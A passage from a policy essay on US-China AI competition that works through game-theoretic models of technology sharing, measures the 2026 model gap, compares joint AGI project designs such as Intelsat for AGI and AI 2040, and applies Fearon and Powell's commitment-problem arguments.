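When ordinary discoveries are worth more, the laggard keeps doing research however far behind it is. In the main example, the players value each period 5% less than the one before. Research succeeds 40% of the time, and each frontier discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough, so the breakthrough takes 25 periods on average if only the leader does research. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period, winning is worth 1 per period and losing is worth -4. Each player's research also causes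 each side an expected loss of 0.25 per period from accidents.

A distant laggard that rediscovers something the leader already knows earns 0.45 in every later period, which is worth about 8.6 today. A 40% chance of rediscovery is therefore worth about 3.4, while research and the laggard's own accidents together subtract only 1.25. So the laggard races even if it has no chance of making the breakthrough.

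The leader loses the same 8.6 by handing over a discovery. It accepts that loss only to avoid a race, which it fears less the further ahead it is. The table shows the amounts obtained by solving the model with these values, in units of one period's research cost. They reproduce the pattern Stafford and Trager report.

| Gap in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning an open race | Laggard's gain from keeping the deal | Leader's gain from keeping the deal | Outcome |
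|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.1 | Laggard races |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 | Deal holds |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 | Leader stops sharing |

The deal holds only when the gap between leader and rival is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. Even at a gap of two, the leader gains less from keeping the deal than it spends on research in one period, so a small change in Washington's judgment would end it.

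High stakes make this kind of deal more likely because a leader will keep a bargain with a rival it is beating only if it is afraid of losing. If the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1, the laggard is willing to let the leader win at any gap. But the leader no longer minds a race enough to share to avoid one, so it stops sharing at every gap.

Stafford and Trager assume that losing is equally bad for both players, but one rival may fear domination more than the other. If the penalty for losing is 10 for both, they can still make a deal when the laggard is three or four discoveries behind. But if the penalty is 10 for the laggard and only 4 for the leader, they cannot make a deal at any gap, because the laggard will cooperate only if it is at least three discoveries behind, and the leader only if the laggard is at most two behind. So a leader with little fear of losing cannot make this bargain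 with a rival that fears it greatly.

The value of ordinary AI matters as much. If an ordinary discovery is worth 1.1 per period instead of 0.9, with everything else as in the main example, no gap between the leader and the laggard makes the exchange work. The leader prefers to keep its discoveries, and any laggard close enough to worry it prefers to race. AI companies are already worth trillions of dollars for ordinary commercial reasons, which is probably the strongest objection to applying the model's hopeful result to the present.

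The model also leaves out sabotage and war, and it assumes that losing does the laggard a fixed amount of harm, which the laggard knowingly accepts. The laggard cooperates because it would probably lose the race anyway, and getting technology in the meantime is better than nothing. The deal does not make the leader's eventual victory less threatening.

### If the players can cheat

In the main version of the model, each player can see what the other does. Stafford and Trager also consider versions in which first one player and then the other cannot.

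In the first case, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's technology. Using its own discoveries openly would reveal the research, and so would an accident. For some parameter values, the laggard gains by cheating, and the leader, expecting this, never agrees to share. But if the breakthrough is far off, or accidents are likely or very damaging, secret research isn't worthwhile, and the deal holds even though the leader cannot check whether the laggard is cheating.

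In another version of the model, the leader can hide its discoveries. The laggard can no longer demand one old discovery for each new one, so the leader shares one every *K* periods instead. But a leader that has had bad luck may have nothing left to share, and the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating, so the deal may collapse even if the leader has not cheated. The deal can still be worth making if the chance and the value of ordinary discoveries are both moderate and any one discovery is unlikely to be the breakthrough.

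Neither version covers the case in which the two sides can't observe each other. Stafford and Trager argue that large-scale cheating would show up in hiring and purchases. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2022, since AI systems do a growing share of AI research and a secret project would need fewer people, though it would still need a lot of chips and electricity.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines how much a company can gain by cheating before others detect it. Companies agree to develop AI no faster than is safe, at a fraction *g* of full speed, and each learns of a breach only after a lag *L*. A company that secretly goes at full speed gains a permanent lead of *L* × (1 − *g*). If the agreed pace is half of full speed and detection takes six months, the cheat ends up three months ahead. An all-out race is possible with any lag, but a shorter lag makes restraint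 possible in more cases. One way to shorten it is to put an outside evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, inside each company to report on unreleased models. Beijing and Washington seem unlikely to let each other's evaluators in on those terms, though they might accept one from a third country.

### The gap in late 2026

Open-weight models provide the best recent measure of the gap because the strongest of them are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days they took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, while Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, was 177 days behind.

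Other measures give larger gaps. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models of all kinds had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. A separate Epoch AI comparison for the first months of 2026 put open-weight models four months behind closed ones. The gap also depends on the test. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that in October the Moonshot model scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By December it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

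Comparing a three-month lag with the model's gap of two discoveries requires an estimate of how far away the breakthrough is. In the main example, a discovery takes 2.5 periods on average and the breakthrough takes 25, so a gap of two discoveries equals about a fifth of the remaining time. A three-month lag would therefore match that gap if the breakthrough were 15 months away. If the breakthrough were two and a half years away, three months would be like a gap of one, and China would race. If it were only ten months away, three months would be like a gap of three, and the United States would stop sharing. With a seven-month lag, the deal would work if the breakthrough were about three years away.

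These dates are only illustrations, since they depend on the example's payoffs, but they show that a three-month gap is not obviously too small or too large. They also show that the deal depends heavily on what each side believes about timing. If Washington thinks the breakthrough is close and Beijing thinks it is distant, the Americans will think China cannot catch up, the Chinese will think they can still win, and both will turn the deal down.

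A lag in months can also hide a larger difference in resources. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Stafford and Trager assume that the leader and the laggard make discoveries at the same rate. A laggard with much less computing power would probably make them more slowly, so its threat to race would be weaker than its models' test scores suggest, and the leader would have less reason to share. A model of AI competition from RAND, an American research institute, tracks gaps in technology, hardware and use in the economy separately, because a lead in one can increase the lead in the others until the follower can no longer compete.

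Test scores also reflect how much the follower learns from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* separates the *calendar lag*, the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, from the *catch-up time*, how long the leader could stop improving and remain ahead. They differ because some of the leader's knowledge spreads to the follower, and the follower loses this help once it draws level. The 93-day figure is a calendar lag. It also counts only released models, and companies may have stronger unreleased ones.

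### The terms of access

In the model, technology is a single good that the leader hands over in units. In practice, a leader can share AI on many terms, and can make each one stricter or more generous. The table shows how the two sides see the strict version of each term.

| Term | Strict setting | Why the giver wants it | What worries the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A narrow model, for example one that reads medical scans | Few military uses | It cannot answer the giver's general models |
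| Generation | A model one or more generations old | The giver keeps its lead | The receiver may already have something as good |
| Safeguards | The model refuses dangerous requests | Less misuse | The giver decides what is dangerous |
| Monitoring | The giver watches how the receiver uses the model | Early warning of cheating | The giver learns the receiver's plans |
| Speed | Limits on speed and on the number of copies | No rapid build-up of AI labour | The receiver is slower in any contest that depends on pace |
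| Computing power | Enough to run models but not to train them | The receiver cannot build a competitor | It cannot go back to its own research |
| Revocability | The giver can end access at any time | Cheating has a price | So does disagreeing with the giver about anything else |

Nearly every design choice that makes the giver safer also makes the offer less reassuring. Revocability is the hardest case because the leader needs it to enforce the bargain. If the rival resumes its forbidden research, the leader can cut off access. But the leader could also do so over a trade dispute or Taiwan, or because a new president dislikes the deal. Given the dependence that Dennis and colleagues warn of, a frightened government may see generous but revocable access as an early stage of domination.

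The other terms leave more room for compromise. A leader could permanently hand over a narrow defensive tool, such as a vaccine design or a fix for a software flaw, with little risk to itself. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States gives China data from its tracking of objects in space so that their satellites don't collide. That sharing works because a collision would hurt both countries. Such gifts are worth making, but they do little to reassure a rival that fears the leader itself.

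Monitoring can also be partial. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could classify the kind of work customers run, to spot anyone training a high-risk model. A receiver might accept that more easily than having a foreign company read its prompts. Chips with built-in limits could do the same job without a provider watching, but they still need a lot of research. Dennis and colleagues also concede that any device that lets outsiders see how a country uses its chips reduces the independence that sharing was meant to give it.

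Computing power for running models is getting harder to separate from computing power for training them, which complicates a compromise that would allow only the first. Models do better at mathematics and reasoning when they use more computing power per question, and developers use existing models to write training data for new ones. A country with a lot of capacity for running models can therefore do part of the work of building better ones.

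Older models are the obvious candidates for permanent gifts, since the leader already has newer ones. But Chinese models trail American ones by three to seven months, so a year-old American model would offer China nothing it lacks. Washington would be alarmed at giving away a model recent enough to interest Beijing. A year-old model could still mean a lot to Kenya or Indonesia.

### A connection or a copy

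Most of these terms depend on whether access is through an API or downloadable weights. An API (application programming interface) lets customers' software use a model on the company's own servers, so the company can monitor requests, refuse some of them, and slow or end the service. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model unmonitored and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

Suppose China is three months behind the United States and stops training frontier models in exchange for access to American models through an API. If the US government ends that access after two years, as it did for foreign customers of the strongest American models in June 2026, China will have no American model, and its own best models will be about 27 months behind. China could resume training frontier models, but the United States would have little reason to worry.

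Stafford and Trager anticipate this in a footnote, where they class API access with payment because it lets the laggard use technology without learning how it works. By their argument, then, the most controllable way of sharing AI has the same weakness as cash. The laggard's threat weakens while it receives the benefits, and so does the leader's reason to keep providing them. Customers can still gain some knowledge from an API by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Distillation makes API access a little more reassuring to China, but American companies try to prevent it.

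If China instead received the weights of each American model three months after its release, it would still have a model three months behind the frontier when the deal ended, and nobody could switch it off. This would be power sharing in the full sense, and much closer to the arrangement that holds without an enforcer in the theoretical model.

Even with a model's weights, China would remain partly dependent on the United States. Large models need many chips to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, or about 3 terabytes at one byte each, so just holding it in memory takes 22 Nvidia H200s, the chips whose sale to China the two governments have argued over. Weights also don't include the training method, so China could run and adapt an American model but might not know how to train its successor. Stafford and Trager's idea of sharing knowledge goes beyond weights. They suggest that the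 leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date, and they count training the other side's scientists as a form of sharing.

They also assume that a laggard can stop for years and then do research as well as before. In practice, laboratories that stop lose engineers and working habits, so a government that had closed its frontier programme would need time to rebuild it. To keep its threat credible, the laggard would need to maintain teams, chips and perhaps some research in neighbouring areas, all of which it would also need in order to cheat. Stafford and Trager think a real agreement might allow such research.

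So a leader that wants this bargain to last has to help preserve its rival's ability to compete. American export controls aim to do the opposite, and Washington's reasons for them are not only selfish. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) analysed when states deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits until it has caught up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, it takes the risk. A sharing deal that kept China three months behind for years, and then broke down in anger, would leave the two countries in the second situation.

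## Sharing control through joint projects and infrastructure

The case for sharing control starts from a weakness in Stafford and Trager's bargain. Even when the bargain holds, the laggard has to live with whatever the winner decides.

Suppose the United States asked China to stop building frontier models in return for money, medicines and access to American AI. China would give up a programme it could not quickly rebuild, while the United States kept full control of the technology. If a later president abandoned the deal, China would have gained little by stopping. A Chinese government that foresaw this would refuse, and if relations were bad enough it might attack American datacentres while it still could. On this argument, China would stop only in exchange for some power over the American programme, such as *control rights*, meaning a formal say in how Americans train and use their strongest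 models.

The argument for sharing control gets stronger the more powerful one expects AI to be. According to *AGI and World Government*, from the research group Forethought, the first project to reach superintelligence might quickly automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army, disarm every other military without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building an equal system. The project could hand some of this power back, for example by publishing its models, but only if it chose to. A state with no say before the project reached superintelligence could not count on getting one afterwards.

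In Patell and Guest's game, a gift raises the level of danger at which a rival would rather attack than wait, whereas shared control lowers the rival's estimate of the danger. If a rival sees an 80% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80% chance that the United States will get it, and a 60% chance that the United States would then subjugate others, the combined danger is 38%, so at the earlier threshold of 25% the rival attacks. If a veto over hostile uses cuts the last estimate to 30%, the danger falls to 19% and the rival waits. But a rival with a threshold of 2.5% would wait only if that estimate fell below about 4%, so a very frightened government needs a nearly foolproof veto.

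Many ways of involving China in American AI development would give it no power to stop that work. The United States could invite Chinese scientists to help with safety research, let other governments add their own tests to the ones it runs on new models, or brief them regularly. These steps would require little of the United States and would give Beijing a better view of what the Americans were building.

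### Designs for a joint project

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the most centralised design in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most economically valuable work. MAGIC would be the only laboratory in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would order cloud companies to block any other training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual measure of the computing used to train a model), and would deny AI chips to non-member countries. The laboratory would be in a neutral country such as Singapore, without internet access, and scientists who leaked its secrets could go to prison.

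Every member would share in the results, which Hausenloy and colleagues expect to begin with scientific breakthroughs such as cancer treatments. Only a small, vetted group would see the research, and the laboratory would check its findings before passing them even to member states. Hausenloy and colleagues promise members influence over the direction of AI but set no rules for voting, vetoes or leaving. The lack of rules may not trouble a country with no AI industry, but China would be closing its frontier companies in return for undefined influence.

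*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes two similar proposals. Tolga Bilge would have a Joint AI Safety Laboratory build models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and would ban everyone from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would set the limit by judging risk, and would reserve for an international laboratory any model whose risks went beyond "tolerable". OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so Bilge's limit would move most commercial work on language models into the joint laboratory. A lower limit requires each country to hand over more of its work, which gives it more need for a vote in how the laboratory is run.

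A joint project could also provide a way to end a moratorium. States would halt frontier development and resume only once a jointly monitored project exists. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that if the agreement requires a particular state to take part, that state has considerable influence over how long the halt lasts. If China's participation were required, it could block the restart without securing any votes in the project, though it would lose that power once it joined.

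Other plans exclude rivals from joint projects. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, and that no advanced chips be exported to states without certified regulation. China might eventually qualify for the chips, but it would have no part in the joint training.

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes a model in which one or more corporations would build AGI under rules set by their government, and people and governments around the world could buy shares. Bostrom also wants stronger corporate governance and better protection against expropriation. The model is attractive because share ownership and property law already exist, so nobody would have to design a new institution in a hurry. A Chinese state fund could collect dividends and probably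 vote at shareholder meetings. But directors would run the company day to day under the host government's law, and Washington can already block foreign investments it considers a security risk.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, also called "Plan A", the United States and China share control over hardware instead of building a joint laboratory. They agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and each country continues to regulate its own companies. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States puts nearly all its datacentres in Mongolia, where its chips need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. Chinese datacentres go to Canada. The scenario calls this arrangement "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

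Under a 2026 design for a project run by several states, a central body would hold most of the world's advanced chips at a few remote sites. It would develop the strongest models and let states use them for approved purposes. About 30% of members, acting together, could switch the chips off. If that failed, a state with the necessary missiles could bomb the sites with little risk to civilians.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out "Intelsat for AGI", an American-led project with nine founding states. It takes its name and many of its rules from Intelsat, a satellite consortium of the 1960s.

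| Design | Who holds the weights | Who votes | Who can shut it down | What a dissenting member can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The laboratory, at one site | Not settled | The laboratory | Leave, with no frontier programme of its own |
| Open Global Investment | The company | Shareholders, within the host government's rules | The company or the host government | Sell its shares |
| *AI 2040* | Companies in each country | No joint vote | Each side can stop the other's chips | Stop the other side's chips and lose its own |
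| Body run by several sovereign states | The body | Member states, with larger majorities for harsher penalties | The body, or about 30% of members | Find enough allies to reach 30%, or attack the sites |
| Intelsat for AGI | The founding states, each with part of an encrypted copy | Countries, in proportion to their stake | The leaders of the founding states | A founder can use its kill switch; others can leave and lose their benefits |

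### Intelsat and Intersputnik

The United States set up Intelsat partly to beat the Soviet Union. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how America could win the space race. The country was behind in human spaceflight but ahead in communications satellites. A worldwide satellite system would also spread American culture in developing countries. Washington had reason to hurry because the telephone company AT&T was planning its own system, which would have served mainly rich countries.

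In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three directors appointed by the president, to build a communications satellite system together with other nations. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements that formed Intelsat. Members put in capital, paid for what they used and received a return on their investment. They got free access to the technical data and could own their ground stations, while COMSAT ran the system. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

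Each country's share of the votes was based on its expected use of the system, which gave the United States just over 60%. Later members could hold no more than 17% in total, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%, and nothing could pass without American consent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also required another 12.5% on top of the American votes. Canada, Japan and Australia held 8.5% in total, so the United States needed at least some European votes. If members had not agreed within 60 days on budgets, contracts, launches or the satellites themselves, the additional requirement fell to 8.5%, which those three countries could supply without European votes.

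The Europeans could therefore block some important decisions, but only if they voted together. Countries other than the United States had a little under 40% of the votes, so blocking a measure took more than about 27%, and the Europeans had roughly 31%. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) treats Intelsat's history as proof that governments can jointly build a technology with both commercial and strategic value. The United States could have built the satellite system alone, but it chose partners before anyone pressed it to, because imposing the system on others would have spoiled the propaganda victory it wanted.

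American dominance was meant to be temporary. The interim agreements committed members to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40% however much the country used the system. COMSAT handed over management by 1979, and members gained a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which the interim agreements had forbidden. American negotiators had expected to make these concessions. They wanted control over the early choices, above all the type of satellite, and knew that their technical lead would shrink. Forethought notes that Washington may be less willing to make the same trade over AI if it expects its lead to grow.

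The Soviet Union took no part in these negotiations. Within a month of the 1962 law, American officials had decided to keep the talks out of the United Nations, partly because they feared Moscow would stall there and partly because poorer countries would ask for one vote each. If the Soviet Union had joined later, it would have had to share the 17% set aside for newcomers, in an organisation where the Americans held a guaranteed veto. In 1971 it launched a rival system, Intersputnik, which stayed small.

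Allies and rivals wanted different things from a satellite consortium. The Europeans wanted access to the technology and some say over a system they would have to use. They considered threatening to build their own, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated the best deal they could. Most of them already depended on the United States for defence and had accepted that, so an American majority at Intelsat added little to their dependence. The Soviet Union had its own rockets and satellites, and joining would have strengthened a project meant to reduce its influence.

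Intersputnik is only weak evidence about how a rival would treat an offer to share control of AI. Most Soviet long-distance calls stayed inside the Soviet Union, so Moscow lost little by going without Intelsat. A country that stayed out of a joint AI project might lose much more. The two satellite systems could also coexist with little danger, because neither threatened the other side's survival. But if China answered an American-led AI project by building its own, the result would be the race that the offer was meant to prevent.

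### Votes that cannot block anything

The nine founders of Intelsat for AGI would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, half split equally and half by population. Other countries and large companies could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries would vote.

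A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide those alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and which principles should govern its behaviour.

China could join, but not as a founder, because Forethought assumes that Washington would refuse. Forethought also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. China would get about 0.9% of the votes for free. If it also bought every share on sale, it would have just under 24%, short of the third it would need to block a major decision. The founders' 67% is just enough to pass anything without China. If companies bought all the shares on sale instead, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 votes that counted, or about 67.5%, and would need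 the agreement of only five other founders.

These rules protect America's allies quite well, since any four founders could block a major decision. They do much less for China. The project would promise never to use AI to violate the sovereignty of any country in good standing, but the founders would decide, by the same two-thirds vote, which countries were in good standing and how to enforce the promise. China would own a profitable investment in the project, but the other owners could vote to cut China off.

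The value of a minority vote also depends on whether a member could manage without the project. Middle-sized powers have more to bargain with over AI than they had over satellites, because the United States needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to get its chips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that these countries could pool their computing power and build frontier models without either superpower. By its count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The prospect of a joint venture like Airbus or Europe's Galileo navigation satellites would strengthen these countries' bargaining position with the United States. China has a stronger alternative than any of them because its models are only months behind the leaders, so terms that Britain would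 find generous could easily seem worse to China than carrying on alone.

### Whether the host can seize the project

Voting rights would not protect the other members if the country hosting the datacentres could ignore them. Half of the computers in Intelsat for AGI would be in the United States, and Forethought worries that the country might take over the datacentres once the project had built AGI. Forethought therefore proposes giving the leaders of all the founding states access to kill switches, and encrypting the model's weights so that unlocking them would require six of the nine founders to act together.

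A standard way to split a secret uses points on a line. Suppose three countries want to share the number 7 so that any two of them can recover it. A machine picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, say *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives one country the point (1, 10), another (2, 13) and the third (3, 16). Any two points fix the line and therefore the secret. One point alone is useless, because a line through that point could cross the axis at any number. To require six countries out of nine, the machine uses a curve of degree five instead of a line. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders so that fewer points than required reveal nothing about the secret.

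The method is sound, but it protects weights only in storage. To run a model, a datacentre has to decrypt the weights and load them into its chips, and a useful model runs all day. The company that trained the model also had the complete weights at some stage. Chips that decrypt data only inside the processor would make copying harder. However, a government that owns the building, has plenty of time and can give orders to the chip's designers would still have a good chance of copying the weights, and the leading designers of AI chips are American.

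The host could also disconnect a kill switch. The "continue" messages in *AI 2040* are harder to defeat because the American chips stop if China falls silent, and forging a message would require China's secret key. Placing American datacentres in Mongolia adds protection, since China could disable them without attacking American territory. Plan A needs these precautions because both countries would keep accumulating chips while they hold back, and if the deal collapsed they could use them all for AI research at once. Forethought calls this "dry tinder" and warns that it could cause an explosion in AI capabilities that would not otherwise have happened, so for someone who puts the ordinary risk of extinction from AI at 10%, Plan A without the hostage chips could be worse than no deal.

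Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats the host states, Canada and Mongolia, as convenient sites, when they would bargain over sovereignty, security guarantees and access to the technology. Mongolia lies between Russia and China, so the American datacentres there would be within easy reach of Chinese troops. This exposure is deliberate, but an American president would have to explain it to Congress.

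Two governments that can each shut down the other's economy might use that power for reasons unrelated to AI. China could threaten American chips during a crisis over Taiwan. It might also calculate that its own economy depended less on AI and would recover sooner if both sides shut down. The trigger for a shutdown could be as unclear as Wildeford and Delaney think it is under MAIM, since experts might disagree for weeks about whether a rival had started a dangerous AI project. Both governments would therefore want to know beforehand how to settle a dispute without destroying anything. Plan A explains in detail how each side would monitor the other's computers, but it has little on how they would settle disputes.

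Putting a joint AI project in a neutral country such as Singapore avoids giving either the United States or China the advantage of being host. But Singapore could not defend such a valuable site against either of them. Both would probably want their own guards inside, and control of the site might depend more on those guards than on the treaty.

### Whether a leader would accept equality

Giving China half the votes, or a veto over everything, would answer many of these objections. The difficulty is getting the United States to agree. A simple calculation shows when it might. Suppose the United States would win an open race with probability *q*, the race has a probability *D* of ending in a disaster that ruins both countries, and a joint project has a lower probability of disaster, *J*. If winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, the race is worth *q*(1 − *D*) to the United States. An equal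 share in the joint project is worth (1 − *J*)/2. So the United States should accept if *q* is below

(1 − *J*)/(2(1 − *D*)).

| Chance of disaster in a race | Chance of disaster in a joint project | The leader accepts equality if its chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 53% |
| 30% | 10% | 64% |
| 80% | 27% | Any figure, even 100% |

The last row uses two estimates from *Agreements Have a Clock*, one for a race at full speed and one for a joint pause of 12 months. A leading country that believed them should prefer half of a joint project even to a race it was certain to win. Under the first row's assumptions, a country would agree to a joint project only if it thought the race was nearly even. Officials who say that whoever wins AI wins everything presumably hold views closer to the first row.

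An unequal split is easier to agree on. With the risks in the second row, a leader that thinks it has a 90% chance of winning would want at least 70% of the joint project, and its rival would gain from any share above 8%. Any division between those limits would suit both if they could divide control as they divide profits. Under majority voting they can't, because a country with 25% of the votes is outvoted whenever the others agree.

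They could divide control by subject instead. The United States would run the project and decide most questions, while China would have a veto over a short list, such as training a successor, using the system to find another country's submarines, or making it loyal to a single state. Intelsat for AGI, as Forethought summarizes it, has a similar core idea, giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day. Forethought has allies in mind, but the approach might suit a rival better, because a country that fears attack has little interest in which company wins a contract. The United States would also give up much less than half of its freedom.

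A veto that protects China also gives it something to bargain with. If training a successor needed Chinese consent, Beijing could withhold it until Washington lifted a tariff. In the design run by several sovereign states, about 30% of members must agree to use the off-switch, which makes blackmail by one country harder but also means that China could not protect itself without allies. Nobody has found a threshold that removes both problems. Limiting the veto to acts that would threaten a country's survival probably comes closest, though the two governments would argue about which acts those were. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on something similar in 1946, when the Soviets objected to losing their veto over punishments under the Baruch Plan, an American offer to put atomic energy under international control.

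Giving both countries a copy of the weights on the day the project finished training each model would do away with votes and kill switches. But neither country could make the other keep the safeguards, and thieves would only need to steal the less secure copy.

Sharing the same model would also not give both countries equal power, because what a country can do with a model depends on how many copies it can run. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75% and China's at 15%. The United States could therefore run five times as many AI workers, and if those workers helped design the next model, it could pull ahead again. China might ask for an equal number of chips, or for a quota by population, which would entitle it to about four times as many as the United States. The US government has spent years restricting sales of advanced chips to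 China, so it would find either demand much harder to accept than sharing the model weights.

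## Why a promise may fail once the leader is far ahead

If the United States refuses China half the votes or an equal number of chips, it can still promise China a share of whatever American AI produces. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell give the most rigorous reason to think that even a generous, sincere promise would not reassure China. They wanted to explain why states fight wars that leave everyone worse off, and neither had AI in mind.

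### The price of waiting

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because fighting destroys lives and wealth, there is always some division of the disputed goods that both sides would prefer to war. The commitment problem can still lead them to fight if one side is growing stronger.

Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in every period. Each period, the leader proposes a split, and the rival either accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins a war takes everything from then on. The rival would win with probability *p* if it fought now and *p'* if it waited until the leader had pulled ahead. Fighting reduces its payoff by *c*. The rival gives weight δ to the future, so if δ is 0.9, the present period carries a tenth of the weight and all later periods together carry nine tenths.

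Fighting now is worth *p* − *c* to the rival. If it waits, the most the leader can do for it today is hand over everything, which is worth 1 − δ. From the next period on, the leader need only offer enough to stop the rival from fighting, and fighting will then be worth *p'* − *c*. All the later periods together are therefore worth δ(*p'* − *c*). The rival does better to act now if

*p* − *c* > (1 − δ) + δ(*p'* − *c*).

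If *p'* is smaller than *c*, a later war would leave the rival worse off than getting nothing. The rival would then accept any terms, so the last bracket counts as zero.

The table uses δ = 0.9, *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the odds in a war between the United States and China.

| Rival's chance of winning later | Worth of fighting now | Worth of waiting, if the leader hands over everything today | Result |
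|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.4 | 0.415 | Deal holds |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.28 | Rival attacks |
| Near 0% | 0.4 | 0.1 | Rival attacks |

The deal fails once the rival's later chance falls below about 43%. In the last row, where the leader has a decisive strategic advantage, the rival would get only a quarter of what it expects from a war even if the leader gave away everything it has today.

A permanent share of 40% would be enough for the rival, because it would be worth the same 0.4 as fighting. If war also costs the leader 0.1, the leader can expect 0.4 from fighting and 0.6 from peace on those terms. Any lasting split that gave the rival between 40% and 60% would suit both of them, but nothing binds the leader to one.

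In Fearon's model, the leader takes as much as it can. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out the most a rising state could credibly promise, which is everything except what it could secure by fighting. If the leader is certain to win a later war but would lose 0.1 by fighting it, it might leave the rival 0.1 in each later period to avoid that loss. Waiting is then worth 0.19 to the rival instead of 0.1, still less than half the value of attacking. Powell concludes that bargaining breaks down whenever power shifts within a single period by more than the amount peace would save.

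### What the argument assumes

A promise can fail even if the leader means no harm. In Fearon's account, the two governments fully understand each other's motives, and the weakening state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than an invasion. In July 1914, German leaders ran a serious risk of war partly because Russia's army was growing, and a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans even if it never attacked anyone. Russia might have liked to promise moderation, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He does not claim that Germany's fear of a stronger Russia caused the war by itself, since Berlin seems to have hoped Russia would back down, but it made Berlin much more willing to take the risk.

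By the same reasoning, the United States could justify Chinese fears without conquering China. It could set the terms on Taiwan, trade and the South China Sea, and China would have no good way to respond. This also weakens the case for the costly signals that Patell and Guest examine. A signal can show that today's American government means well, but China worries about what any American government would do with that much leverage.

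The most questionable assumption is that a leader always takes whatever it can get, since governments do sometimes keep promises they could safely break. Suppose the leader hands over everything today and promises half of everything afterwards. With the same numbers, the rival should wait if it thinks the leader is at least two-thirds likely to keep its word. If the leader promises 40%, the rival needs to be about 83% sure. That is a lot of confidence to place in a competitor's future presidents, especially when OpenAI gave up its cap on investors' profits years before there was any windfall to share.

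The cost of war matters just as much. With these numbers, the rival would wait if fighting cost it 0.4 or more, even if it expected to be helpless later. Powell's version of the model gives a more general limit for states that care about the future almost as much as the present. If war destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake, the rival attacks only if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). That threshold is 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake. If war destroys half, the threshold is 100 points, so no fall is large enough to make attacking worthwhile.

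A nuclear war between the United States and China would surely destroy more than half, so the case for a preventive attack depends on keeping the attack small. Katzke and Futerman (2024) suggest in *The Manhattan Trap* that a rival might believe it could do this by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons against datacentres and chip factories, expecting that Washington would not start a nuclear war in reply. They add that the option of a limited strike may make an attack more likely, because it looks less reckless. A government could easily be wrong that the conflict would stay limited.

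### A slow lead and a sudden one

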